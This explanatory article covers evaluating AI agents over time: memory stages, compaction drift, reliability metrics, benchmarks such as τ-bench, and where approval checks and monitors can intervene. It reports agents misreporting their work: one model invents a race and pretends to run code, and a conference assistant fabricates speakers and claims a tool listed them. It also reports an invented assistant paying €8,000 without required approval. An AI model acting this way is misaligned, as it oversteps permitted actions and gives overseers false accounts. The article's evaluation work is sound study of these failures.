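# AI agents that retrieve, route, act and remember: evaluating them over time and choosing where to intervene

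## How an agent retrieves, routes, acts and remembers

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment service. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. It supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools, the memory and the permission rules. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as transferring money or deleting a file. An agent works in sessions, and only what the harness has saved carries over from one session to the next.

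Until recently, researchers used the word "agent" loosely. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some papers in 2023 and 2024 applied it to any model that could call a calculator, while others required planning, memory and reflection.

The tasks have since grown long. The newest figure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is about one working week of a human's time, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. This is a press account, and the figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. The figure is also shaky, since readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the previous set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

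### One turn of the loop

Suppose an invoice arrives at a small firm whose assistant handles supplier bills. The harness assembles a text for the model from the system prompt, the task, the invoice and whatever remains of earlier work. It may then retrieve, which means searching a collection and adding results, such as the supplier's contract or a note from last month, to that text. Next, a router sends the request to a particular tool, model or sub-agent (a second agent with a narrower job). In some systems the router is a separate component with fixed rules, while in others the model itself picks from a list of tools.

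The model now writes a tool call, which names the tool and fills in its parameters (payee, account and amount). The harness runs the call and returns the result, a confirmation or an error message, to the model. The harness may also save something to memory. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

Hu and colleagues write the decision at step t as aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q), where the model's policy π chooses the action aₜ based on the observation oₜ, the retrieved memory mₜ and the task Q. The environment's next state depends on its current state, the action and some chance. The agent sees the environment only through its observations, so it can be wrong about the environment's state.

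A tool call can fail in several ways. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the cloud-management company MontyCloud, distinguishes between choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong inputs, and making correct calls in the wrong order. An agent trying to enlarge a server makes the second mistake if it enters the name of a region where the server's identifier belongs. The study also looks at the error messages that tools return. A bare "Operation Failed" can lead the agent to repeat the attempt, whereas a message that names the missing permission gives it something to act on.

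### Retrieval, memory and compaction

Retrieval and memory often share the same machinery, and people confuse them. Retrieval is an operation that can draw on documents someone else maintains, such as contracts or a tax guide, or on the memory store, which holds information that the harness saves and can bring back in later steps or sessions. Historically, according to Hu and colleagues, classic retrieval-augmented generation has given a model static outside sources, while agent memory has kept taking in material from the agent's own actions and their results. They concede that the distinction is now less clear, and that researchers in both fields discuss some of the same systems as answers to the long-term memory problem.

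The difference still matters when tracing a fault, because a wrong contract has to be corrected by its owner, whereas a wrong memory may be the agent's own earlier mistake, now treated as fact. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that one bad write can pollute the memory store for many steps.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide memory into four stages in order to locate such faults:

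- **Writing** turns a session into something to keep: a summary, a list of facts, a note.
- **Storing** keeps it, through whatever happens in the meantime, such as a move to a new database.
- **Reading** fetches part of the store for the question at hand.
- **Using** is the model's reasoning over what it has received, which includes telling the right entry from similar ones.

Writing to memory is difficult because it happens before anyone knows what the later question will be. Du describes harnesses that decide what to keep by fixed rules (summarise every so many exchanges, delete after so many days), harnesses that let the model save and search through tool calls, and systems that train the model to manage its memory. Reading depends on the search query, and the incoming message is often a poor one. For example, a user who asks why "that" crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago,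 not the stored sentence that most resembles the question. Some systems also read from memory only once, at the start of a task, so they may never retrieve a rule that becomes relevant at step 30. Even when the right material has been retrieved, the model may fail to use it, because models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material near its beginning or end.

Other papers divide memory differently. Du has writing, managing and reading; Hu and colleagues have formation, evolution and retrieval; *Learning to Remember* (2026) counts five operations. They differ partly because, as *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, surveys apply "memory" to different levels of a system, so their schemes do not match one to one. The advantage of the four-stage version is that its last stage covers use. Du's scheme and that of Hu and colleagues leave use to the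 policy π. That is tidy, but someone investigating a wrong payment wants to know whether the fact was missing or the model had it and did not use it.

Compaction is a special kind of writing. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a long task or email thread eventually fills it. The harness then has a model summarise the older part and replaces the original with the summary. A harness can also keep the latest exchanges and drop the rest, summarise at several levels of detail, or let the current question determine what stays in full. All of these methods can lose information. Du calls the cumulative effect summarization drift. Each pass discards details that came up rarely, such as a rule that someone stated only once. In Du's example, which is constructed rather than measured, an instruction never to call the production database directly disappears by the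 third summary.

### Three sessions with a supplier

An invented case shows how these parts interact. A firm gives an assistant access to its mail, its supplier records and a payment tool.

In session 1, the bookkeeper tells the assistant that payments above €5,000 need her approval, and the harness stores a supplier's account number. In session 2, the supplier writes that its account has changed. The message is part of a long thread, which the harness compacts. In session 3, an invoice for €8,000 arrives, and the assistant pays it to the old account without asking the bookkeeper. The bank's confirmation reaches the supplier's order system, which releases a delivery.

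Two things went wrong, and they need not have the same cause.

| Where | The €5,000 rule | The supplier's account |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1, writing | The harness saves the account number and treats the rule as passing conversation | The harness saves the number without a date, so nothing marks it as old later |
| Session 2, compaction | The summary leaves out the rule | The summary mentions "new bank details" and omits the number |
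| Session 2, storing | A tidy-up of the store deletes the rule as unused | The new number lands beside the old one, and both look current |
| Session 3, reading | A search for the supplier's name finds nothing about approval limits | The search returns the old entry |
| Session 3, using | The model has the rule in its text and passes over it | The model has both numbers and picks the old one |
| Session 3, routing | The request goes straight to the payment tool instead of to the bookkeeper | The assistant consults an outdated supplier list instead of its memory |
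| Session 3, tool call | The tool accepts any amount | The model identifies the new number and fills in the old one |

Every row ends in the same payment, but the repairs differ. A better search cannot find a rule that the harness never saved, and more careful summaries won't help if the model had the rule and ignored it. The assistant's manner would not have revealed the error. Zhu and colleagues stress that a fluent reply can hide the fact that memory no longer supplies a value, and an old account number looks as valid as a new one. Saving every new number immediately would not solve the problem, because thieves often steal payments by sending forged notices of changed bank details.

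### The trace, the answer and the state of the accounts

To learn which row applies, someone has to reconstruct the run. A run's trajectory is its ordered sequence of observations, decisions and actions; the formal definition in Hu and colleagues also includes the state of the environment at each step. The trace is the part of the trajectory that the logs recorded. In the invoice case, the trace very likely contains the payment call, with its amount and account number. It may well lack the entries that the search returned, or the thread before the summary replaced it. Without those, it is hard to tell a failure of writing from a failure of reading.

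The assistant's answer can also fail to match the environment state, which is the condition of the files, databases and accounts that the agent can change. "Invoice paid" is a fair closing message because €8,000 did leave the firm's account, but inspecting the environment state shows that the money is in an account the supplier no longer uses and that no approval is on file. Akshathala and colleagues found the same gap when they tested an agent system in production at MontyCloud. The agents completed their tasks but departed from the expected policies or validation steps, and the existing assessment methods had not caught this.

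The delivery is a downstream consequence, an effect that an action has on other systems or other people, often after the run has ended. The firm could check every entry in its own books and find no sign that a truck had left the supplier's yard.

### Why a fixed model behaves differently later

Nobody retrained the model between sessions 1 and 3, so its weights, the numbers learned in training, stayed the same. Yet the assistant might have asked for approval on the first day but not in the third session.

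In the formula for a single step, the weights stay fixed while everything that goes into the model changes, which explains most of why an agent's behavior changes over time. The memory signal mₜ changes as the store fills and the harness rewrites its summaries. Observations change when tools do, for example when a bank adds a field to its payment form or a search service starts to rank its results differently. The deployer edits the system prompt or adds a routing rule. The agent's surroundings also change on their own, as suppliers change banks and invoices get larger.

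Zhu and colleagues write the memory update as Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ), where Mₜ is the store, Hₜ is the dialogue of the latest session and U is the writing procedure. θ covers the procedure's settings, including its prompts, any word limit and the model that writes the summaries. If a firm replaced only that model, its assistant could therefore behave differently even though the model that answers had not changed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a swap of this kind made some memories lose facts they had held.

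An agent's behaviour can also vary by chance, because language models usually draw their output at random from a range of likely continuations. The same input can lead to a request for approval on Monday and a payment on Tuesday. Drift, by contrast, is a change in an agent's behaviour over time on tasks that it should handle as before. If the assistant would reliably have asked the bookkeeper in session 1, its failure to ask in session 3 is drift. The wrong-account error is not drift, because the assistant's behaviour stayed the same after the world had changed. A test that only compared this month's behaviour with last month's would therefore catch the missing approval but not the wrong account.

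### Where someone could step in

An intervention point is a point in the agent's operation where a person or a program can inspect, correct, block, undo or stop it. The earliest ones in the invoice case concern memory. Someone could confirm a new account number with the supplier before the harness saves it. During compaction, the harness could copy standing rules word for word. Du also advises keeping the raw records in an outside store alongside the summaries. At the reading stage, the harness could add the approval limit to every payment task instead of relying on a search to find it.

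Later in the run, the router could send any invoice above €5,000 to the bookkeeper. An approval check, an intervention point that must approve an action before the harness carries it out, could come directly before the payment. The check may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The payment tool could also enforce its own limit, regardless of what the agent's memory contains. A monitor could halt the run midway, and after the payment someone could still try to recall the transfer.

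Some of these places are outside the firm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval, and the user could have withheld the authority to buy. The airline could also have required a human's consent. In the invoice example, the bank and the supplier are in the airline's position, and the supplier could hold the delivery until the money reaches its new account.

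## Repeated runs in simulated workplaces

The firm can't tell from one wrong payment how often its assistant would make the same mistake. To find out, it could copy its mail, supplier records and payment tool into a sandbox where no real money moves, and give the assistant the same invoice repeatedly. Simulated workplace tests work this way. Before each run, the test software resets the databases to a fixed starting state. It then gives the agent a task and lets it act until the conversation ends. Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task's author marked as correct.

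### A shop, an airline and a bank

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools that read or change it, and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or exchange per order, so there is a single correct outcome. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. How it otherwise words its replies and how many records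 it looks up do not affect the result.

Such tasks are hard to write because a vague instruction can have two right answers. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task the agent rarely or never completed successfully. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, then completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

τ²-bench, which appeared in June 2025 according to its co-author Barres, extended the benchmark with 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also operate tools, as happens in technical support (described briefly in *MUA-RL*, 2025). In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which added spoken conversations and a simulated bank and fixed faulty older tasks.

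*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank. Its 97 tasks draw on 698 internal documents, which the agent has to search for the rules and for the names of some of its tools. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2 did best on a single run, completing 25.52% of tasks, and no agent completed more than 13.40% of tasks in all four runs. Even agents that received the right documents at the start completed at most 39.69%, so searching is only part of the difficulty.

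These figures date from March 2026, and newer models may well have passed them. They also apply only to the banking domain, and a "τ-bench score" means little without its domain and version. On the 278 tasks of *τ-Voice*, for example, GPT-5 scored 85% in text, while voice agents scored 31% to 51% with clean audio.

### Every run or any run

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, because a programmer can run the tests and keep the attempt that works. In customer service, the agent gets only one attempt at each request, and customers with the same request should get the same result.

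Suppose the invoice assistant succeeds in 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.1⁸, which is as good as certain. To estimate the two measures, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and averages over tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

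C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

The 43% figure also depends on every task having the same 90% success rate. If the assistant always succeeded on nine tenths of the tasks and never on the rest, its average and its pass^8 would both be 90%. Real agents are somewhere in between. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, which means that its failures clustered on certain tasks. Clustering makes it easier to decide where to intervene, because a router can send a known kind of difficult task to a person, which it can't do when failures fall at random on ordinary tasks.

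Repeated runs can also change how agents rank. In the organisers' baseline results for CAR-bench, an agent competition, GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on single runs (0.68 against 0.67) but lower when a task counts only if all three runs succeed (0.53 against 0.58).

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If a firm's agent errs one time in ten and a second copy checks its work, the firm therefore can't assume that both will err only one time in a hundred. Multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the errors are independent.

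### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton, is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It derives four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics, from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

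| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Trajectory, distribution | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Trajectory, sequence | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
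| | Environment | Accuracy after format changes such as renamed fields, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
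| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, whose 165 questions require browsing, reading files and running code, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off random sampling, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task five times, made tool calls fail at a rate of 20%, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

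Outcome consistency is computed from the agent's success rate p on each task. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average of this score over all tasks. An agent with p = 0.8 scores only 0.6² = 0.36, which is the difference between the 68% chance that two of its runs agree and the 32% chance that they disagree. An agent with p = 0.2 also scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the metric has to be read alongside accuracy.

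Five runs is also a small sample, which makes an agent look steadier than it is. A task with a true p of 0.8 will score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

Even so, outcome consistency can differ between agents with similar accuracy. In the Princeton group's dashboard table *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent has 80.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.65, while another has 78.5% and 0.50. A third agent has only 32.1% accuracy but a higher consistency than either, 0.69, because it fails so regularly. These comparisons are tentative because there are only 26 tasks with five runs each, and the accuracy gap between the first two agents is three runs out of 130.

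Trajectory consistency compares the paths an agent takes in repeated runs. Suppose one run asks for approval, pays and records the payment, while another pays, asks for approval and records the payment. Both use the same three actions, so the distribution metric is 1. The sequence metric counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. Here two edits over three actions give a score of one third. The agents in the study had much higher distribution scores than sequence scores, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". This suggests tying an approval check to the payment call itself, since a check that expects the payment at a fixed step would often miss it. However, the metric compares an agent only with itself, so an agent that always pays before asking for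 approval can still get a perfect score.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. To compute their safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of a hundred therefore scores 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.70, adding safety would raise its average to 0.77. The researchers report safety separately and would treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

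The main finding is that over 24 months of releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Models became better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but many had trouble when someone reworded the request.

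Part of the gap is an artefact of the scale. Most models already scored close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics, so the average had little room to rise, and a point of accuracy isn't comparable with a point on a composite score. The study also used only one harness per benchmark. The results for consistency and prompt robustness are more useful, and they don't depend on the composite. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a model that is always right would be reliable, but no model is there yet, and two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

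Predictability bears most directly on where to intervene. A policy of letting the assistant act when it is confident and calling the bookkeeper when it isn't would mostly have failed on the airline tasks. All the agents were overconfident, and for most of them, keeping only the high-confidence tasks raised accuracy no more than picking tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, so a program that recomputes the amount before each payment seems likely to work better than asking the agent whether it is sure.

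### Grading the result and grading the steps

Comparing final states is fast, cheap and objective, but it misses any forbidden step that still leads to the right result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a correct return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. That caller is the real passenger, but the next one might have guessed the reference. Improper disclosures can also go undetected, because τ-bench checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts but not what else they contain.

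In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) instead graded the agent's steps. They wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions about how an agent should go about a task. A language model reads the whole trace and answers them, and the compliance score is the percentage of yes answers. A weighted version deducts more for skipping a high-risk step. They tested three agents this way on 15 GAIA questions and five new ones.

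One new question was about the points that older Formula 1 drivers scored in a certain race. The GPT-4.1 agent answered correctly and got a weighted compliance score of 84, losing compliance points because it added up the drivers' scores itself instead of using the code tool. The GPT-4.1-mini agent followed the procedure almost perfectly and scored 97, but it picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong answer. The o3-mini agent scored 25 because it skipped the race calendar, invented a race and pretended to run code. On the GAIA questions, o3-mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini (40% against 33%) but much less compliant (44 against 70), so a buyer comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose o3-mini despite its made-up tool calls.

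GPT-4.1 lost points for adding five small numbers without a calculator, which is a good way to get the total, because the checklist's author had made the tool mandatory. This shows the weakness of step checks. Gritta and colleagues set aside the question of whether the calculator should have been mandatory, and describe writing precise questions that still allow different routes as "a tricky balancing act". Checklists are safest for steps that matter whatever the result. If the assistant pays €8,000 without the bookkeeper's approval, the payment is a breach even when the account number is right, but it doesn't matter whether the assistant looked up the supplier before or after opening the contract.

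### Faulty judges and faulty answer keys

The judge that applies a checklist is usually another model. Gritta and colleagues compared three model judges with human annotators. GPT-4.1 agreed with the humans on 95.6% of the answers for the GAIA tasks and 98.1% for the new ones. o3-mini agreed on 91.3% and 74.1%, and on the new tasks it often failed to produce a yes or no for each question. GPT-4.1 also judged its own runs. Known biases of model judges include preferring their own style of output and preferring long answers (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*).

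Agreement of 96% may be enough for comparing average scores, but it isn't enough for finding rare violations. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain a forbidden step and the judge is wrong 4% of the time in either direction. It will flag nearly all of the 10, plus about 40 harmless runs, so four out of five alarms will be false, and someone has to read all 50 or so flagged runs. The survey describes judges that can use tools, for instance to query the system and check whether a file changed, so they depend less on opinion. Rabanser and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to find violations and acknowledge that validation by humans is still to come. Their instructions to the judge call a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 "high", the range for exposed personal data, but their scoring formula counts it as medium, with half the weight.

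Answer keys can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton study used only the other 26. If all 24 had been impossible to pass, a flawless agent would have scored 52%, so GPT-4o's 35% in 2024 is weaker evidence about the model's ability than it seemed. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the clean one, accuracy was clearly higher on the clean set. Calibration was too, because a wrong key makes a justly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent fails an impossible task every time, which the formula counts as consistency.

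The error can also lie in the harness. In December 2025 the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results after finding that its file of worked examples contained test tasks. Shi and colleagues took more precautions with the bank tasks. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through a valid solution by hand, and after the main experiments the team reviewed all the trajectories again for unintended shortcuts.

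### What a hundred clean runs prove

Suppose the assistant handles 100 simulated invoices and never pays a thief. If the true rate of such payments is h, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is taken to be the h at which this chance is 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − h) is about −h when h is small, h ≈ 3/n, or about 3% for 100 invoices. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

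For 100 clean runs the limit is 3%, so a firm with 10,000 invoices a month could still be making 300 payments to thieves. An assistant that pays a thief on one in every hundred invoices has a 37% chance of passing all 100 runs. The firm would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

Repeating the same few tasks provides less evidence than running the same number of different tasks. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs and a limit of 2.3%, but if each task nearly always ends the same way, the firm has learned little more than it would from 26 runs, for which the limit is 11%. Rabanser and colleagues quote aviation's target for catastrophic failures as below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target would take three billion hours without a failure. Few firms will repeat 30,000 runs every time someone edits the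 system prompt, but Pan and colleagues add that test evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, so a new model, prompt or tool means testing the affected parts again.

A better use of 100 runs is to make the dangerous situation common. If every test invoice comes with a forged notice of new bank details, 100 clean runs limit the failure rate to 3% of forgeries. If one real invoice in 1,000 comes with a forgery, the agent would make at most three wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. Reliability engineers call this accelerated testing, and fault injection uses the same idea to find the weak component. Accelerated testing covers only the dangers that someone thought of, and the test forgeries have to be as good as real ones.

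### What the reset removes

The reset makes runs comparable, but it also removes the conditions under which the invoice case went wrong, because the agent never re-summarizes a summary and no mistake carries over to affect a later run. An agent could therefore have a perfect pass^8 and still forget the €5,000 rule in its third week.

Repeated runs measure chance variation. They cannot show drift, because the tester holds the model, the tools and the data fixed. Running the same test every month, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, would show the effect of a new model version or a changed tool, but each run would still begin with the same memory. Testers can see what accumulates only if they let memory carry over between sessions.

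Simulated workplaces also leave out downstream consequences. The grading program inspects the database when the conversation ends, and simulated suppliers don't deliver anything. The database records a payment that the bank could recall within a day the same way as one that can't be recovered.

Rabanser and colleagues leave reliability over long sessions to future research and note that current benchmark tasks last minutes. They cite Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, as an early warning. It gave sensible answers at first, but in long conversations it turned hostile or professed love to its users. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length, which in effect forced the kind of reset that tests apply before every run.

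## Tests that replace or break retrieval, routing and tools

If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account in 12 of 100 simulated runs, the firm knows how often the assistant fails but not which part to repair. To find out, the firm can replace one part with a version that is always right, for instance by giving the model the correct contract instead of letting it search, and count how many of the 12 failures disappear. It can also break a part on purpose, for instance by making the supplier lookup time out, and count the new failures.

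Replacing a component with a perfect one shows the most that improving it could achieve. If perfect retrieval reliably cuts failures from 12 to 10, a better search engine will prevent at most two of them. Breaking a component, called fault injection, shows how well the rest of the system works without it. A component can look unimportant in one test and vital in the other. For example, replacing a search tool that already works almost perfectly gains little, but the agent may be unable to do its task when that tool fails.

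### Not found, or found and ignored

A search agent can answer wrongly because it never found the right document, or despite having found it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, counted both kinds of error for six agents. The agents answered the same 830 questions using the same search engine and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain enough to derive each answer. An error counted as a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved none of these documents, and as a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one.

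Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. All six used the same search engine but found between 52% and 79% of the key documents on average, so much of the difference came from the queries they wrote. On 366 questions, some agents found a key document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Question difficulty can't explain this gap because both groups answered the same questions, but a more knowledgeable agent may also write better queries.

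Liu and colleagues also replaced retrieval by giving the relevant documents directly to GPT-4o, which answered 87.5% of the questions, against an average of 59.5% for the six agents. GPT-4o also replaced the agents' own models, so the 28-point difference doesn't measure the value of perfect retrieval alone.

*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) has a cleaner design, which kept the same mid-sized model and gave it the correct specification for each business request. The two agents still completed only 26% and 36% of their 78 runs each, mainly because they failed to use the tools or left out required fields. In the simulated bank from the previous section, agents that had the right documents from the start also failed most tasks. Even with perfect retrieval, agents seem to fail more often when they have to act on what they read than when they only have to answer a question.

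*SearchAuditor* (2026), a second study of search agents, attributes only 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never retrieved and the other 77.2% to mishandling what it had. This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the two studies classify errors differently. Liu and colleagues check mechanically whether a key document was retrieved, while *SearchAuditor* classifies each failure by its primary error. If an agent settles on the wrong candidate early and stops looking, Liu and colleagues could count that as a retrieval gap and *SearchAuditor* as mishandling. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of *SearchAuditor*'s failures, so the disagreement may be smaller than the 22.8% figure suggests. Missing evidence also caused a larger share of failures among agents that searched little (29% to 33%) than among those that searched a lot (16% to 19%).

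Two categories of error are also too few for choosing some repairs. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) divides 3,273 errors into wrong document (35.7%), right document but wrong page (23.0%), right page but wrong answer (28.8%) and refusal to answer (12.6%). *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces an agent's attempt to answer a question about a mosque. The search results listed three of the four right pages, but the agent opened a list of the world's largest mosques instead and named the wrong one. A better search engine or a better reader would not have helped, because the agent never opened the right pages it had found.

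The timing of a replacement also matters. If a tester inserts the right documents only at the end, the agent has already written its later queries in response to poor results. *CoSearch* (2026) therefore intervenes at every search, moving any retrieved document that contains the answer to the top of the list so that the agent's next query builds on better results. This test measures the effect of perfect ranking, not perfect search, because it can't add documents the search engine didn't retrieve.

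### Scoring a route

A tester can score a router by comparing where it sent each request with where the request should have gone. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) does this for a router that chooses among models of different sizes. The correct choice is the smallest model that can do the task, so the router can err by picking a model that is larger than necessary or too small to succeed. Tasks that no model can do are counted separately, since no route would have helped. On 354 search tasks, the router's most common mistake was picking a larger model than necessary. The smallest model could have handled 65% of the tasks sent to one of the two larger models and 61% of those sent to the other.

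That is wasteful, but it may still be sensible, because the mistakes do not cost the same. Suppose a shop's assistant has one sub-agent that pays refunds and another that searches the shop's policies. A message arrives that could be a refund request or a question about the refund policy. The costs here are invented:

| Sent to | Customer wants a refund | Customer is asking about the policy |
|---|---|---|
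| Refund sub-agent | €0 | €60, for a refund nobody asked for |
| Search sub-agent | €1, for an extra search | €0 |

If the router assigns a 90% probability to a refund request, sending the message straight to the refund sub-agent has an expected cost of 0.1 × €60 = €6, where €60 is the cost of a wrong refund route. Searching first has an expected cost of 0.9 × €1 = €0.90, where €1 is the cost of an unnecessary search. The router should therefore search first unless the probability is above 60/61, or about 98%. At 90%, searching first is the wrong route nine times out of ten, so a test that counted correct routes would score the more expensive policy higher.

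*TUPLE-Bench* (2026) gives the general rule. For each destination a, the router multiplies the estimated probability q(t) of each request type t by the cost C(a, t), adds up the results, and picks the destination with the lowest total. The benchmark uses assigned costs rather than measured losses, so a firm would have to supply its own. The probabilities also have to be accurate, because a router that reports 99% when it is correct 90% of the time will pay out too many refunds.

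The experiments on choosing between models are discouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores from that benchmark: 48.8 for picking a model at random, 68.0 for always using the best single model, and 71.9 for the best router. A router with hindsight, which picked a model that had answered correctly whenever there was one, would score 91.6. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and also found that they levelled off below the hindsight score.

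The 20-point gap between the best router and picking models in hindsight overstates what routing could gain, though. If 33 models guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, but no router could know in advance which one. The four-point gain over the best single model is a better guide to what current routers add.

Choosing between kinds of work may be easier. In Chen, Gu and colleagues' *OrchestraBench* (2026), a router that relied on keywords and labels handled all 16 cases where these matched the request and none of the 10 where they were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the full description, got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the description's words with fixed examples got 24, so most of the advantage came from using the description at all. The cases are few, and the researchers, who work at the company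 Anote, wrote the labels themselves.

A longer list of tools also makes it harder to choose the right one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small and now dated models chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often from a list of 100 than from a list of 10. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports sharp drops in accuracy as the number of available tools grows, but tasks with more tools were also more complex, so list length was not the only cause.

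### A question about speakers

A small case shows what these scores leave out. *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an assistant that a developer at Sentry, a software-monitoring company, built to help visitors plan their days at a conference. Its router sends each question down an "info" path or a "search" path. When the developer asked about famous speakers, the router sent the question down the info path, whose only data tool, getTracks, returns each track's name, colour and description but no speakers.

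The agent replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and it named a founder of Stability AI who does not exist. When asked for its source, it claimed that getTracks had listed the speakers. The trace showed a successful call to getTracks, so the answer looked well founded until someone read what the call had returned.

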